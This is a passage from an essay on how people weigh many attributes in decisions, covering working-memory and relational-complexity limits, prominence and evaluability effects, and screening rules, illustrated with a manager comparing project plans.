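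*Seven, plus or minus two* quotes Miller as calling it "a fundamental mistake" to treat the limits on memory and subitizing (recognizing how many objects there are without counting) as parts of one process. Cowan is more open to a connection, because people who do well at one of these tasks also tend to do well at the other. Both may depend on how many objects a person can attend to at once.

Neither limit covers how many things a person can relate to each other. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) separates this ability from memory with the example of adding 79 and 86 in one's head. Keeping a partial result for later is storage, while adding 9 and 6 is processing, because the answer depends on both numbers together.

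Halford and colleagues define relational complexity as the number of variables a person has to consider together in one step. If someone's choice of restaurant depends only on how much money they have, there are two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also affects the choice, but more so when the person has plenty of money, there are three. If hunger also makes the person spend more, but only when they aren't poor, there are four. Halford and colleagues think adults can handle about four variables at most, although the limit isn't sharp.

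Halford and colleagues arrived at their figure of four partly from memory experiments, arguing that a chunk and a variable are both independent units of information, so it doesn't independently confirm Cowan's four. They also asked 30 academics and graduate students to name the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two factors, fourteen said three and six said four. These answers are only people's opinions of their own ability, so the idea needed a direct test.

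### A test with bar graphs

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain gave 30 academics bar graphs showing how two to five fictional factors interacted, and asked them to correctly complete sentences describing the graphs. The participants were used to interpreting this kind of data, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005). The researchers timed them and asked after each problem how confident they were.

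A graph shows a two-way interaction if, for example, fast plans fail more often than slow ones and the difference is larger for plans nobody can undo. To see this, a reader has to compare fast with slow plans among those that can be undone, do the same among those that can't, and then compare the two differences. In a three-way interaction, the result of that last comparison depends on a third factor, such as how well people monitor the plan. Each further factor adds another layer of comparison. If every factor has two values, a graph needs 16 bars to show a four-way interaction and 32 to show a five-way interaction.

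Interactions suit this test because people can't interpret the factors separately and then combine the answers. The factors were also fictional, so participants couldn't rely on chunks they had already learned.

In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. One participant said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart". With five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell as the problems became more complex.

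The experiment shows a steep decline, but the exact limit depends on what counts as a variable. The 2005 paper counts only the factors, so a four-way interaction has four variables. The 1998 paper also counts the outcome, as in the restaurant example, so the same interaction would have five. By the 1998 count, the theory had predicted that people could handle three interacting factors. It seems safest to say that three factors are manageable for people with training, four are very hard and five are too many.

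The experiment also doesn't fully separate relating from remembering. Participants could see the graphs, so they didn't have to memorize the data, but some said they kept losing information. They may have forgotten the results of earlier comparisons, and taking notes could have prevented that. The type of graph may matter too, since *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* describes many cases of people interpreting the same data differently when the format changed.

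### Disagreements about the number

The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone objected that chunking and segmentation (dividing a task into steps and doing them one after another) let defenders of the theory explain away any contrary result. If someone seems to handle seven variables, a defender can always say that the person combined some of them or took them in turn. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, Halford and colleagues replied that researchers first have to establish how people do a task and can then count the variables in its hardest step. They said they had used this method to predict the difficulty of several tasks in advance.

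The reply makes the theory testable but the limit hard to apply to everyday decisions, because nobody has worked out the steps a person takes in making them. Researchers disagree even about simple cases. Halford and colleagues count four variables in the proportion a/b = c/d, while Pascual-Leone also counts the two ratios and gets six.

Researchers also still disagree about the memory limit. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments on why Cowan's model has a limit of four units and Pascual-Leone's has seven. In the first three, people saw complex figures either briefly or for longer. A longer look didn't seem to add capacity, because the estimates were the same once the calculation allowed for the extra looks. Other researchers doubt that memory has a fixed number of places and think people can spread their attention over more items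 but remember each one less well.

Some evidence supports Halford's view that the number of items isn't the only thing that matters. *An fMRI study of relational complexity effects in a kanji pair list recognition task* found more activity in brain areas associated with working memory when people had to deal with pairs of Japanese characters, even though there were fewer different characters. However, brain activity is only indirect evidence of a limit.

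### Attributes that simply add up

The weighted additive rule doesn't require relating many attributes at once. For plan D, the manager writes down 1.50 for effectiveness, adds 2.25 for cost to get 3.75, and adds the remaining attributes the same way to reach 7.60. Each addition involves only three numbers: the old total, the amount to add and the new total. Multiplying a score by its weight also involves three.

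With fifty attributes, the manager would need ten times as many of these steps, but no step would be more complex. Halford and colleagues make the same point about counting peas in a box, which takes many steps but is never difficult. So a limit of four related variables doesn't prevent people from weighing more than four independent attributes. This fits the diamond experiments, in which many people kept using a compensatory rule with eight attributes.

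A manager who works without notes can still run short of memory. While scoring a plan, the manager has to remember the best plan so far, its total, the running total for the current plan and which attribute comes next. That is about four chunks, before any multiplication. This may partly explain why people in the pilot tests by Bettman and colleagues found more than four attributes so difficult.

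### Attributes that depend on each other

Adding up works only if each attribute has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Suppose a plan's speed is dangerous only if nobody can undo the plan and nobody is monitoring it closely. In the other cases, someone can catch a mistake in time or reverse it later. The number of serious failures per 100 plans might then look like this (the figures are invented):

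| | Slow plans | Fast plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, well monitored | 2 | 2 |
| Reversible, poorly monitored | 2 | 2 |
| Irreversible, well monitored | 2 | 2 |
| Irreversible, poorly monitored | 2 | 12 |

No set of fixed weights can reproduce this table, because speed adds ten failures in the last row and none in the others. The best-fitting sum of separate effects predicts 7 failures instead of 12 for plans that are fast, irreversible and poorly monitored, and 4.5 instead of 2 for plans with only two of these features. It therefore understates the risk of the most dangerous plans and overstates the risk of some safer ones.

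The scores for the four plans have the same weakness. Plan C has the highest speed score, 9, which adds .90 to its weighted total. But if C's monitoring is poor as well as its reversibility, which scores only 3, then its speed makes it dangerous and the manager is still giving it credit for being fast. Using the weighted additive rule carefully can't correct this, because the rule itself counts speed in a plan's favor regardless of its other scores.

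The manager can make the problem easier by segmenting it into steps that each deal with one attribute. The first step is to check whether anyone can undo the plan. If so, its speed isn't a danger. If not, the manager checks the monitoring and treats speed as a danger only if the monitoring is poor.

Working out the instructions is harder than following them. Halford and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? With Sunday as day 1 and tomorrow as x, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which is easy to solve one step at a time. Most of the difficulty is in understanding how the days relate well enough to write the equation. A manager who doesn't already know how speed, reversibility and monitoring interact has a similar problem, and it gets worse if the effects are gradual instead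 of all-or-nothing.

Another way around the limit is chunking, which means combining several attributes into one. A driver can read a car's speed from a dial without thinking about distance and time. The manager could similarly replace speed, reversibility and monitoring with one score for the chance of stopping a mistake in time. That leaves fewer things to relate, but it hides how the parts affect each other. The score alone doesn't show whether better monitoring would make the plan safe, so the manager would have to go back to the separate attributes.

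People who can do neither may fall back on a simpler version of the problem. Halford and colleagues expect them to be right in most cases and to miss only what depends on the full interaction. In the table of failures, a manager who assumes that speed never causes failures is right about seven of the eight kinds of plan and wrong about the dangerous kind. Halford warned in the University of Queensland release that overloaded workers may simplify problems this way and make the wrong decision, particularly under time pressure or in unusual circumstances. The experiment with graphs didn't test that prediction.

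### How far notes and tables help

Notes and tables mainly help with memory. The manager can write down the totals and the plans already dropped, and look up any score again. A table also shows which score belongs to which plan, something people easily mix up. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and rarely by choosing one that hadn't been on it. A manager working from memory might similarly remember a score of 3 on safety margin but connect it with the wrong plan.

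But a table doesn't make the scores accurate. Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard one tone at a time and had to identify it. They could reliably distinguish about six pitches or five levels of loudness. When the tones varied in both, people could distinguish only about nine combinations, compared with about 28 if they had judged pitch and loudness as well together as they did separately. If judging plans is like judging tones, a person who scores several attributes from one overall impression will score each less precisely. Even for a single attribute, a scale from 0 to 10 may have more levels than the person can tell apart.

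The table shows that D is less effective than B but costs less, and the manager still has to decide whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. If the attributes are independent, the manager can choose one weight for each attribute and a computer can do the rest. If they interact, the right weight for speed may be different for every combination of the other attributes. With four other yes-or-no attributes, there are 16 combinations to judge.

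## Which attributes survive when people simplify?

When a manager leaves attributes out, the damage depends on which ones. The simulated rules mostly start with the most important attribute, so the least important are the first to be skipped. People also tend to favor the most important attribute, more so when they choose than when they work out a tradeoff. But they can neglect an attribute they care about if they can't tell whether its value is good or bad.

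### Choosing between equals

Many theories of choice imply that a person picks more or less at random between two equally good options. Slovic tested this in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (a 1974 report that became a journal article in 1975) by having people themselves make the options equal.

In the first experiment, 41 students saw two baseball players described by batting average and home runs, with one number missing, and filled in the number that would make the players equally valuable. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, they ranked the same two players along with two others. If they had picked at random, about 10 students would have favored the player with the better batting average both times, and about 10 would have favored the other player both times. Instead, 22 favored the player with the better batting average both times, and 6 favored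 the other.

A second experiment asked 101 students to make the two options in each of ten pairs equally attractive. The pairs included tires, routes to work, and gift packages of cash and coupons. When the students later chose between the options, an average of 78 percent chose the one that was better on the attribute they considered more important, ranging from 64 percent for athletes to 88 percent for gift packages. The students rated importance a week after their first choices, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit those choices. The baseball result doesn't have this weakness, because Slovic predicted in advance that people would favor the player with the higher batting average.

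The attribute that seems most important counts for more when people choose between two options than when they fill in a value that makes the options equal, a task called matching. This difference is known as the prominence effect.

Matching is difficult, and people may do it badly. Slovic therefore ran a fourth experiment without numbers. He asked eleven staff members at a research institute to choose between two typists, one faster and the other producing better-looking work. They were to assume that these advantages exactly offset each other. Ten chose quality. One explained that other people would see the quality of the typing but wouldn't know how long it took. Slovic concluded that people prefer choices they can easily explain and justify to themselves and others.

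But if the options really are equal, always choosing the more effective plan is a harmless tiebreaker. Slovic acknowledged that these experiments didn't show whether people would also reject a better option for one that does better on the prominent attribute.

### Lives against money

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) addressed that question in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. In one problem, traffic accidents in Israel kill about 600 people a year. One safety program would reduce this to 500 for $55 million a year, and another would reduce it to 570 for $12 million a year. About two thirds of those asked to choose took the more expensive program.

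Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programs equally attractive. Suppose the missing number is the cost of the first program. Someone who writes $30 million thinks the program isn't worth $55 million, and should therefore prefer the cheaper program. By this reasoning, only about 4 percent of these answers favored the program that saves more lives.

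The first program saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people who chose acted as if a life were worth more than that, while nearly everyone who matched gave an answer that implied a lower value.

Tversky and colleagues proposed that the weights depend on the task, an idea they called contingent weighting. In its simplest form,

value = w₁ × score on the more important attribute + w₂ × score on the other attribute

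where the ratio w₁/w₂ is larger in choosing than in matching. Suppose one plan leads another by two points on effectiveness but trails it by three points on cost. With the manager's stated weights of .30 and .25, the effectiveness lead is worth .60 and the cost lead .75, so the cheaper plan is better. If the weights shift to .35 and .20 when the manager chooses, the leads are worth .70 and .60, and the more effective plan wins. The manager has used both attributes and traded them off, but not at the rate the manager would give if asked.

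One explanation is that choosing calls for a reason, such as "it saves more lives," while matching calls for an amount. Tversky and colleagues also proposed that people give more weight to information that resembles the answer they have to produce. Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)* describes a pricing experiment by Slovic and colleagues that fits this idea. People put a higher price on a small chance of $9 than on a large chance of $2, but rated the large chance of $2 as more attractive.

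Some of the evidence for this second explanation hasn't held up. The 1988 paper drew on a study from Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity* (1978), but when a large replication project repeated that study in 2018, it found an effect close to zero. A related prediction is that people weigh advantages more when choosing an option and disadvantages more when rejecting one. *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021) tested this with 1,026 people and found no consistent support across eight problems. So telling reviewers to reject bad plans instead of choosing a good one may not make them give drawbacks more weight.

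### Numbers that mean little alone

An attribute can also lose its influence because people don't know what to make of its values. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were looking for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and others saw only one, and all of them named the most they would pay. Read the Sequences gives the averages:

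| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Hsee calls an attribute evaluable if people can judge a value without comparing it with another. Students all know that a torn cover is bad, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. When they see the two dictionaries side by side, they can easily tell that one has twice as many entries. The difference between the two groups that each saw only one dictionary was not statistically significant by itself (p = .1), but the reversal between separate and joint evaluation was highly significant.

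The torn cover was also a yes-or-no attribute described in words, while the entries were given as a number. Hsee's second study used numbers for both attributes. Students said what salary they would offer one or both of two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a fictional language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. According to *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), students who saw both offered the more experienced programmer $33,200 and the other $31,200. Students who saw only the more experienced programmer offered $26,800, and those who saw only the other offered $32,700. The students knew their university's grading scale but had no idea how many programs was a lot.

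The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment that made an obscure number meaningful. Hsee had 202 students price two CD players. One held 5 discs and had .003 percent distortion, and the other held 20 and had .01 percent. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound.

| Average price | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone, no range given | $212 | $256 |
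| Seen together, no range given | $228 | $204 |
| Seen alone, range given | $222 | $177 |
| Seen together, range given | $222 | $186 |

Telling students that most players had between .002 and .012 percent distortion removed the reversal. They could then tell that .003 percent was good and .01 percent was bad without comparing two players.

Knowing the range of possible scores helps people tell unfamiliar scores apart more than knowing the average does. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar test. Without further information, students rated an applicant who scored 1,400 only 0.7 points higher than one who scored 1,100. When they knew that the average was 1,250, they separated scores above it from scores below it, but hardly distinguished 1,100 from 1,200 or 1,300 from 1,400. When they knew the best and worst possible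 scores, their ratings rose steadily with the applicant's score, from 3.0 to 8.3.

Even familiar quantities can be hard to judge alone. In *The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles*, Bateman, Dent and colleagues (2007) found that people rated a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 at 9.4 out of 20. Other people rated the same gamble at 14.9 when it also carried a 29-in-36 chance of losing 5 cents, which made it strictly worse. This is probably because $9 looks large next to 5 cents. In a British version with pounds and pence, students who saw both gambles together preferred the one without the loss.

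The dictionary study doesn't seem to have a direct replication, but a similar set of studies does. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged one option at a time valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup above 8 ounces in an underfilled one, and 24 intact pieces of dinnerware above a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated this work with 403 people in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) reports that the preference for less appeared in all three studies of separate judgment, with differences of .99, .32 and .76 standard deviations, compared with .70, .74 and .97 in the originals. Support was weaker for the unsurprising finding that people prefer the option with more when they see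 both.

### Why a side-by-side table is only half a remedy

In the dictionary study, the obscure attribute, the number of entries, was also the one that mattered more to someone who needed a dictionary. Showing the dictionaries together therefore helped people understand what the number meant and see which dictionary was better on the attribute they cared about.

Reversibility may get less weight in a choice than in a matching task, even when managers can easily compare it across plans. Suppose one plan takes 40 minutes to undo and another takes 6 hours. A manager who sees only the second plan may not know whether 6 hours is long, but seeing both makes the difference plain. If the manager then has to choose and considers effectiveness more important, the prominence effect still reduces the weight given to reversibility. This is an inference from two separate lines of research, since none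 of these experiments varied both the display and the task.

Comparison can also exaggerate differences. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that people who compare options side by side misjudge how much a difference will matter once they live with only one. In a 2021 replication by Anvari and colleagues, people who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 overestimated the difference in happiness relative to people who considered only one number. The replication's results were mixed overall. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either way of evaluating options is reliable. For a project plan, comparison seems the safer default, because if one plan would take several hours longer to undo when it fails, that has consequences even if no one remembers the rejected plan.

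### Gaps and extra information in the table

A table makes comparison easy only if it has the same information about every option. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, had people judge which of two students would get better college grades. Both students had a score on one attribute, such as English skills, and each had a score on a second attribute that was missing for the other. People gave more weight to the shared attribute, even when warned not to.

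*Turning-on Dimensional Prominence in Decision Making* extends this idea to attributes that are explicit for some options and only implicit for others. In its model, an attribute gets more weight when it is explicit for more of the options. Adding a little interest to a checking account can therefore make people less likely to choose it over a savings plan, because the change draws attention to interest, and the savings plan pays more. By the same logic, if only one plan comes with an estimate of how long it would take to undo, the manager may give that estimate little weight.

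Extra information can also count against an option. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia found in four studies that people average the pieces of information when they judge one option alone but add them up when they compare two. Listing a minor job next to an impressive one on a résumé therefore hurts a candidate when people judge that candidate alone. A plan with one major benefit might likewise look worse when judged alone if its description adds several small ones.

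Whether to use words or numbers is less clear. A word such as "poor" includes a judgment of the value, so it should help when someone sees only one plan. But it hides how large the differences are, and someone has to decide what counts as poor. A number shown with its realistic range, as in the experiment with CD players, avoids both problems. Pachur's diamond experiments don't show which is better, because people had learned what every symbol meant and always saw two options.

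### Shortcut or considered priority?

People who follow the prominent attribute may still have weighed the others. Someone who chooses the traffic program that saves more lives may believe that saving lives should come first, and may have given a low figure in the matching task only because they had to name a price. On this reading, the choice expresses the person's values, which the matching task distorts.

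The matching answers have weaknesses. In Slovic's third experiment, 14 smokers identified combinations of cigarettes and money that they valued equally. Slovic excluded five because their answers depended heavily on whether they started from cigarettes or from money. Of the other nine, five consistently took the combination with more money when they later chose between combinations they had matched as equal. They knew they would receive one of their choices, so the effect can persist with small real stakes.

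The strict version of the priority reading, in which saving lives always comes before money, is harder to defend. If it were true, no cost could make the two traffic programs equally attractive, yet people named such a cost. Slovic also interviewed a typist who agreed that greater speed could make up for lower quality but kept choosing quality however Slovic balanced the two. At first, the typist credited the better-looking work with other advantages, such as the intelligence it suggested, and Slovic had to rule these out.

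Slovic later studied cases in which people's choices depart from the values they state. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020), which Slovic co-wrote, people compared imaginary medical projects and then chose between projects they had matched as equally valuable. In the matching task, 88 to 95 percent treated female and male patients as equally valuable, but over 80 percent helped the women when they had to choose. People also favored children over adults and existing patients over future ones, even when the matched alternative would save more patients. So people put who the patients were ahead of the number of lives saved, the attribute they had put ahead of money in the traffic problem.

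This is evidence of hidden preferences, but it doesn't show that people would let more men die to save fewer women. Someone who values 100 women and 100 men equally has to break the tie somehow. People may also hesitate to write down a number that values one sex above the other, and the projects were hypothetical. In later essays on genocide, Slovic argued that governments that profess to value foreign lives choose national security when the two conflict. He was interpreting history and had no matching task to show what tradeoff the officials would have endorsed.

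Several kinds of evidence could distinguish a priority from a shortcut. One test is to show people their matching answers and their choices together and ask which they stand by. A considered priority, like a real lack of interest in an attribute, also shouldn't depend on the number of options or on time pressure. Raising the stakes could help too, since Payne noted that incentives should matter more if people are saving effort than if the effect works like a visual illusion. But Payne's list of benefits includes ease of justification, so a manager who has to defend the choice to others might rely on the prominent attribute even more when the stakes are high.

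### The attributes most at risk

| Attribute | What experiments have tested | What is inferred for plans |
|---|---|---|
| Second in importance | It counts for less in choosing than in matching, with two options | Reversibility loses to effectiveness, and more so in large tables |
| In an unfamiliar unit, with no range | It has little influence when people judge one option alone | A risk score means little if a reviewer sees only the recommended plan |
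| Known for only some options | It counts for less than an attribute known for all | A risk that only one plan mentions gets too little weight |
| Hard to justify to others | People cite justifiable reasons when they explain their choices | Reviewers neglect benefits that nobody will notice, such as an accident that doesn't happen |

Most of these experiments used two options and two attributes, so the effects can occur even when people aren't overloaded. Small tables are therefore more of a concern than the research on search would suggest, because a reviewer can read every cell and still give reversibility less weight than intended. In a large table, the reviewer may also fail to read the entries for reversibility, but how the two problems combine is untested.

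## Does screening first and weighing later work?

A reviewer who can't compare a dozen plans on ten attributes could drop most of them with a quick noncompensatory rule and then weigh the rest. The result depends heavily on the screening rule. Among the manager's four plans, a cutoff of 5 on every attribute keeps D, the best plan, but a cutoff of 6 eliminates it before the weighing stage.

Many people choose roughly this way, including most of the phone buyers described earlier. Marketing researchers have studied two-stage choice most closely, because shoppers can't buy a product they never consider.

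### How many options people keep

Consideration sets are usually small. *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) collects figures for dozens of consumer goods, each with 6 to 47 brands on the market. In one database of 23 product categories, the average shopper considered from 2.2 brands of air freshener to 6.9 brands of beer. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) reports that shoppers considered about 4 of 32 deodorants, and that car buyers typically consider 5 or 6 of more than 350 models.

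Estimates of how many options people consider can vary a lot, even for a single product. Hauser and Wernerfelt list 8.1 cars for an American study and 2.0 for a Norwegian one. Part of the variation probably comes from the survey questions. Carson and Louviere (2014) note that surveys ask about consideration in many ways, including one that counts every product in the category that a person has ever bought.

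Screening seems to determine most of the choice. In a 1978 analysis by Hauser, knowing which brands each shopper considered accounted for 78 percent of the explainable uncertainty about what they chose, and their preferences among those brands accounted for the other 22 percent. Screening's share is large partly because narrowing 32 deodorants to 4 already rules out most of the possible purchases.

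### When another option is worth considering

Hauser and Wernerfelt argued that small consideration sets can be rational. A larger set probably contains a better best option, but each additional option takes effort to compare. A person who already considers n options should add another if

E[max(u₁, …, uₙ, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > dₙ₊₁

where u is the value of an option, E[max] is the expected value of the best one in the set, and dₙ₊₁ is the cost of including the new option in the comparison. If the person hasn't evaluated the new option yet, the expected gain also has to cover the cost of finding out about it.

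The condition becomes simpler if all the options look equally promising, their values vary independently along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each costs the same amount d to compare. The person then adds an option as long as

eₙ₊₁ − eₙ > d/σ

where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. A second option adds .56, a third .28, a fourth .18, a fifth .13 and a sixth .10. If comparing an option costs .15σ, the person should therefore stop at four. If the cost falls by half, they should go on to seven.

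Hauser and Wernerfelt tested whether the formula could reproduce the distribution of set sizes in four product categories, assuming that d/σ varies between people. They didn't assume that shoppers do the calculation themselves. For deodorants, the formula predicted that 34 percent of people would consider three brands and 20 percent four, and the actual figures were 32 and 23 percent. The test was lenient, because they chose the average and spread of d/σ to fit the data, and they acknowledged that other theories might fit equally well.

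Choosing among plans also differs from shopping. In the model, shoppers keep several brands because the best one changes with the occasion, as with wine for different meals. A manager usually picks a plan once, so the reason to keep several is that a quick look doesn't settle which is best.

The same reasoning favors keeping some options that look poor on average. Hauser and Wernerfelt's example is retsina, a Greek wine with a resin taste, which may be worth keeping in the cellar because it is the best choice for a few dinners. An unusual plan might deserve a closer look if it could turn out to be very good, even though its expected value is lower than those of the shortlisted plans.

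### Inferring the screen from choices

Researchers can ask people which options they would consider, ask them to state their rules, or estimate both screening and weighing from final choices alone. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, used the last method to study choices among cameras. In their model, a person never chooses a camera that fails their screen, and trades off the attributes of the rest. They estimated that 92 percent of people screened on at least one attribute.

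Wamhoff and Baumgartner (*A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, 2021) reanalyzed the camera data, in which 302 people chose one of six cameras or none, and added two surveys of students. They tested each model on choices they had not used to estimate it.

| | Cameras | Printers | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products per choice | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Choices predicted, additive model only | 44.2% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
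| Choices predicted, screening first | 45.6% | 58.5% | 62.0% |
| People who used no cutoff | 28% | 32% | 18% |
| People who used one cutoff | 46% | 36% | 45% |
| People who used two cutoffs | 21% | 23% | 32% |
| People who used three or more | 5% | 9% | 6% |

Adding a screen improved the predictions by only one to four percentage points. The estimated share of camera buyers who screened was 72 percent rather than 92, so the estimate depends on details of the model. When Wamhoff and Baumgartner also allowed upper limits, about two thirds of the camera buyers seemed to reject cameras for being too cheap, probably because they took a low price as a sign of poor quality. Almost nobody did this with printers or smartphones.

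Direct observation gives similar results. Hauser and colleagues describe a study at MIT in which people sorted 100 descriptions of cars into those they would consider, those they wouldn't and those they were unsure about. They talked aloud during the second half and explained their rules at the end. Most (87 percent) took less than 8 seconds per car, and independent judges classified 76 percent as using a simple rule. *Which decision heuristics are used in consideration set formation?* (Laroche, Kim and Matsui, 2003) found that the conjunctive rule was the most common of five rules for deciding which beers and fast-food outlets to consider.

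### A screen or steep weights

An additive model can often produce the same results as a screen, so it is hard to tell from choices alone whether anyone screened. Suppose a person considers only cars that have all five of certain features. A model that gives one point for each feature and requires five points produces the same consideration set. An additive model can also reproduce the lexicographic rule if each attribute's weight is larger than the weights of all less important attributes combined.

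Some screening rules cannot be reproduced by an additive model, which gives each feature points and accepts options whose total reaches a cutoff. Hauser and colleagues give the example of a buyer who considers a car if it is a hybrid that seats five, or if it is sporty and handles very well. In an additive model, "hybrid" plus "seats five" and "sporty" plus "handles well" would each have to reach the cutoff. "Hybrid" plus "handles well" and "seats five" plus "sporty" would each have to fall below it, since the buyer rejects cars with only those features. This is impossible because the two accepted pairs together contain the same four features as the two rejected pairs, so their combined points must be equal.

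To separate screening from trading off, researchers often limit how much the weights in an additive model can differ, typically allowing the most important attribute at most four times the weight of the least important. The manager's weights, which range from .30 to .10, meet this limit. Simple rules do well by this test. Michael Yee and colleagues found in 2007 that a lexicographic rule fitted 58 percent of people choosing computers and 56 percent of those choosing smartphones better than the limited additive model did. But additive models without the limit predicted about as well as the lexicographic rule for both products.

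An experiment with satellite navigation devices had the same result. Researchers estimated each person's rule from which of 32 devices the person would consider, then used it to predict which of another 32 the person would consider. Screening rules predicted better than the limited additive model, but the unlimited additive model did almost as well as the best screening rule. So people give some attributes far more importance than others, but we can't tell from these predictions whether they drop an option as soon as it fails a requirement. High success rates can also be misleading, because if people consider 20 percent of the products, a prediction that they consider none is right 80 percent of the time.

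The two explanations can still lead to different advice. In the navigation experiment, the additive model gave the Magellan brand a higher average value than Garmin, which implied that a device would gain buyers by switching to the Magellan name. The screening model suggested the opposite, because brand affected consideration only for the 12 percent of people who screened by it, and 82 percent of them preferred Garmin.

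Records of what people read can help show which attributes they use for screening. Johnson, Hardie and colleagues (2006), in *Observing Unobserved Heterogeneity*, recorded the mouse clicks of 59 students who chose among four computers at a time. They treated attributes that a student read mainly in the first half of a choice as likely used for screening, and those read later as likely used for comparison. Adding this information to an additive model improved its predictions of new choices. However, Kerstholt (1990), in *Geven informatie-zoekpatronen integratieregels weer?* ("Do information search patterns reflect integration rules?"), found that people searched less and more unevenly in complex tasks, yet an additive model predicted their choices as well as in simpler tasks. Kerstholt suggested that people may infer unread values from what they know about how attributes go together.

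### The screening attributes lose weight

A screen can also distort the comparison that follows it. *The effects of screening and task partitioning upon evaluations of decision options* (Van Zee, Paluchowski and Beach, 1992) reports seven experiments on how people use the screening information when they later evaluate the remaining options. In *Broadening the Definition of Decision Making* (1993), Lee Roy Beach argued that researchers had concentrated on the final choice and neglected how options get that far. He concluded that screening matters far more than most people appreciate.

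Chakravarti, Janiszewski and Ülkümen (2006), in *The neglect of prescreening information*, found that people give the information they screened with less weight in their final choice, simply because they have already used it. People who screened first made systematically different choices from people who didn't. Once they had chosen a group of options to keep, differences between those options on the screening attributes had little influence on which one they picked.

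This could reverse the manager's decision. Suppose the manager screens on cost and safety margin with a cutoff of 6, which leaves B and D. If the manager then treats those two attributes as settled and weighs only the other three, B wins by 3.90 to 3.55. With all five attributes, D wins by 7.60 to 7.25, because the full comparison counts how much further D was above the cutoff.

Having to search for the remaining information may add to the effect. Kim and Hedgcock (2025) found in *The Mere Search Effect* that people rely more on product information when it was missing and they had to search for it. So a manager who screens on the attributes in the table and then looks up the others might overweight the ones looked up for both reasons. Nobody seems to have tested the two effects together.

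### The odds of losing the best option

Suppose the best option has a probability p of failing each cutoff, independently of the others. The probability that it survives k cutoffs is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each cutoff has an independent .1 probability of eliminating the best option, that option survives five cutoffs with probability .59 and ten with probability .35. A reviewer who uses ten cutoffs will probably eliminate the best option, even though each cutoff seems safe.

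Each added cutoff also removes fewer plans, on average, than the one before. Suppose a reviewer starts with 30 plans and an ordinary plan passes each cutoff with probability .7. Five cutoffs leave about five plans, few enough to compare closely. Five more would leave about one on average, and often none, and would lower the best plan's chance of passing every cutoff from .59 to .35.

Failures are rarely independent, though, and cutoffs can be more lenient:

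| Assumption | Best option survives five cutoffs | Best option survives ten cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Fails each with probability .1, independently | .59 | .35 |
| Same, but its scores have a correlation of .5 | .71 | .60 |
| Same, but it fails either all cutoffs or none | .90 | .90 |
| Same, but it never fails more than one | .50 | 0 |
| Fails each with probability .02, independently | .90 | .82 |

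The second row assumes that the scores follow bell curves. When scores rise and fall together, the same plans fail several cutoffs, so adding cutoffs does less harm. A long list of cutoffs is more dangerous when a strength on one attribute tends to come with a weakness on another, because the failures are spread across more plans. This may well be true after someone has removed the dominated options, since the remaining plans' strengths and weaknesses tend to offset each other.

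The value of .1 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the actual value for plans. People in the camera, printer and smartphone surveys mostly used one or two cutoffs, which would give survival probabilities of .90 and .81. A reviewer working through a written checklist is more likely to use ten.

Losing the best option also matters less when a close substitute survives. Hauser and colleagues think the best of five or six sensibly chosen cars is usually close in value to the best of all 350. But a single cutoff that has little to do with quality can discard a lot of value. In 2008 about half of American consumers rejected General Motors cars without evaluating them, although GM's Buick had tied with Lexus for first place in a dependability study. A buyer who screens by manufacturer rules out cars before comparing their dependability.

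### When to screen, and how

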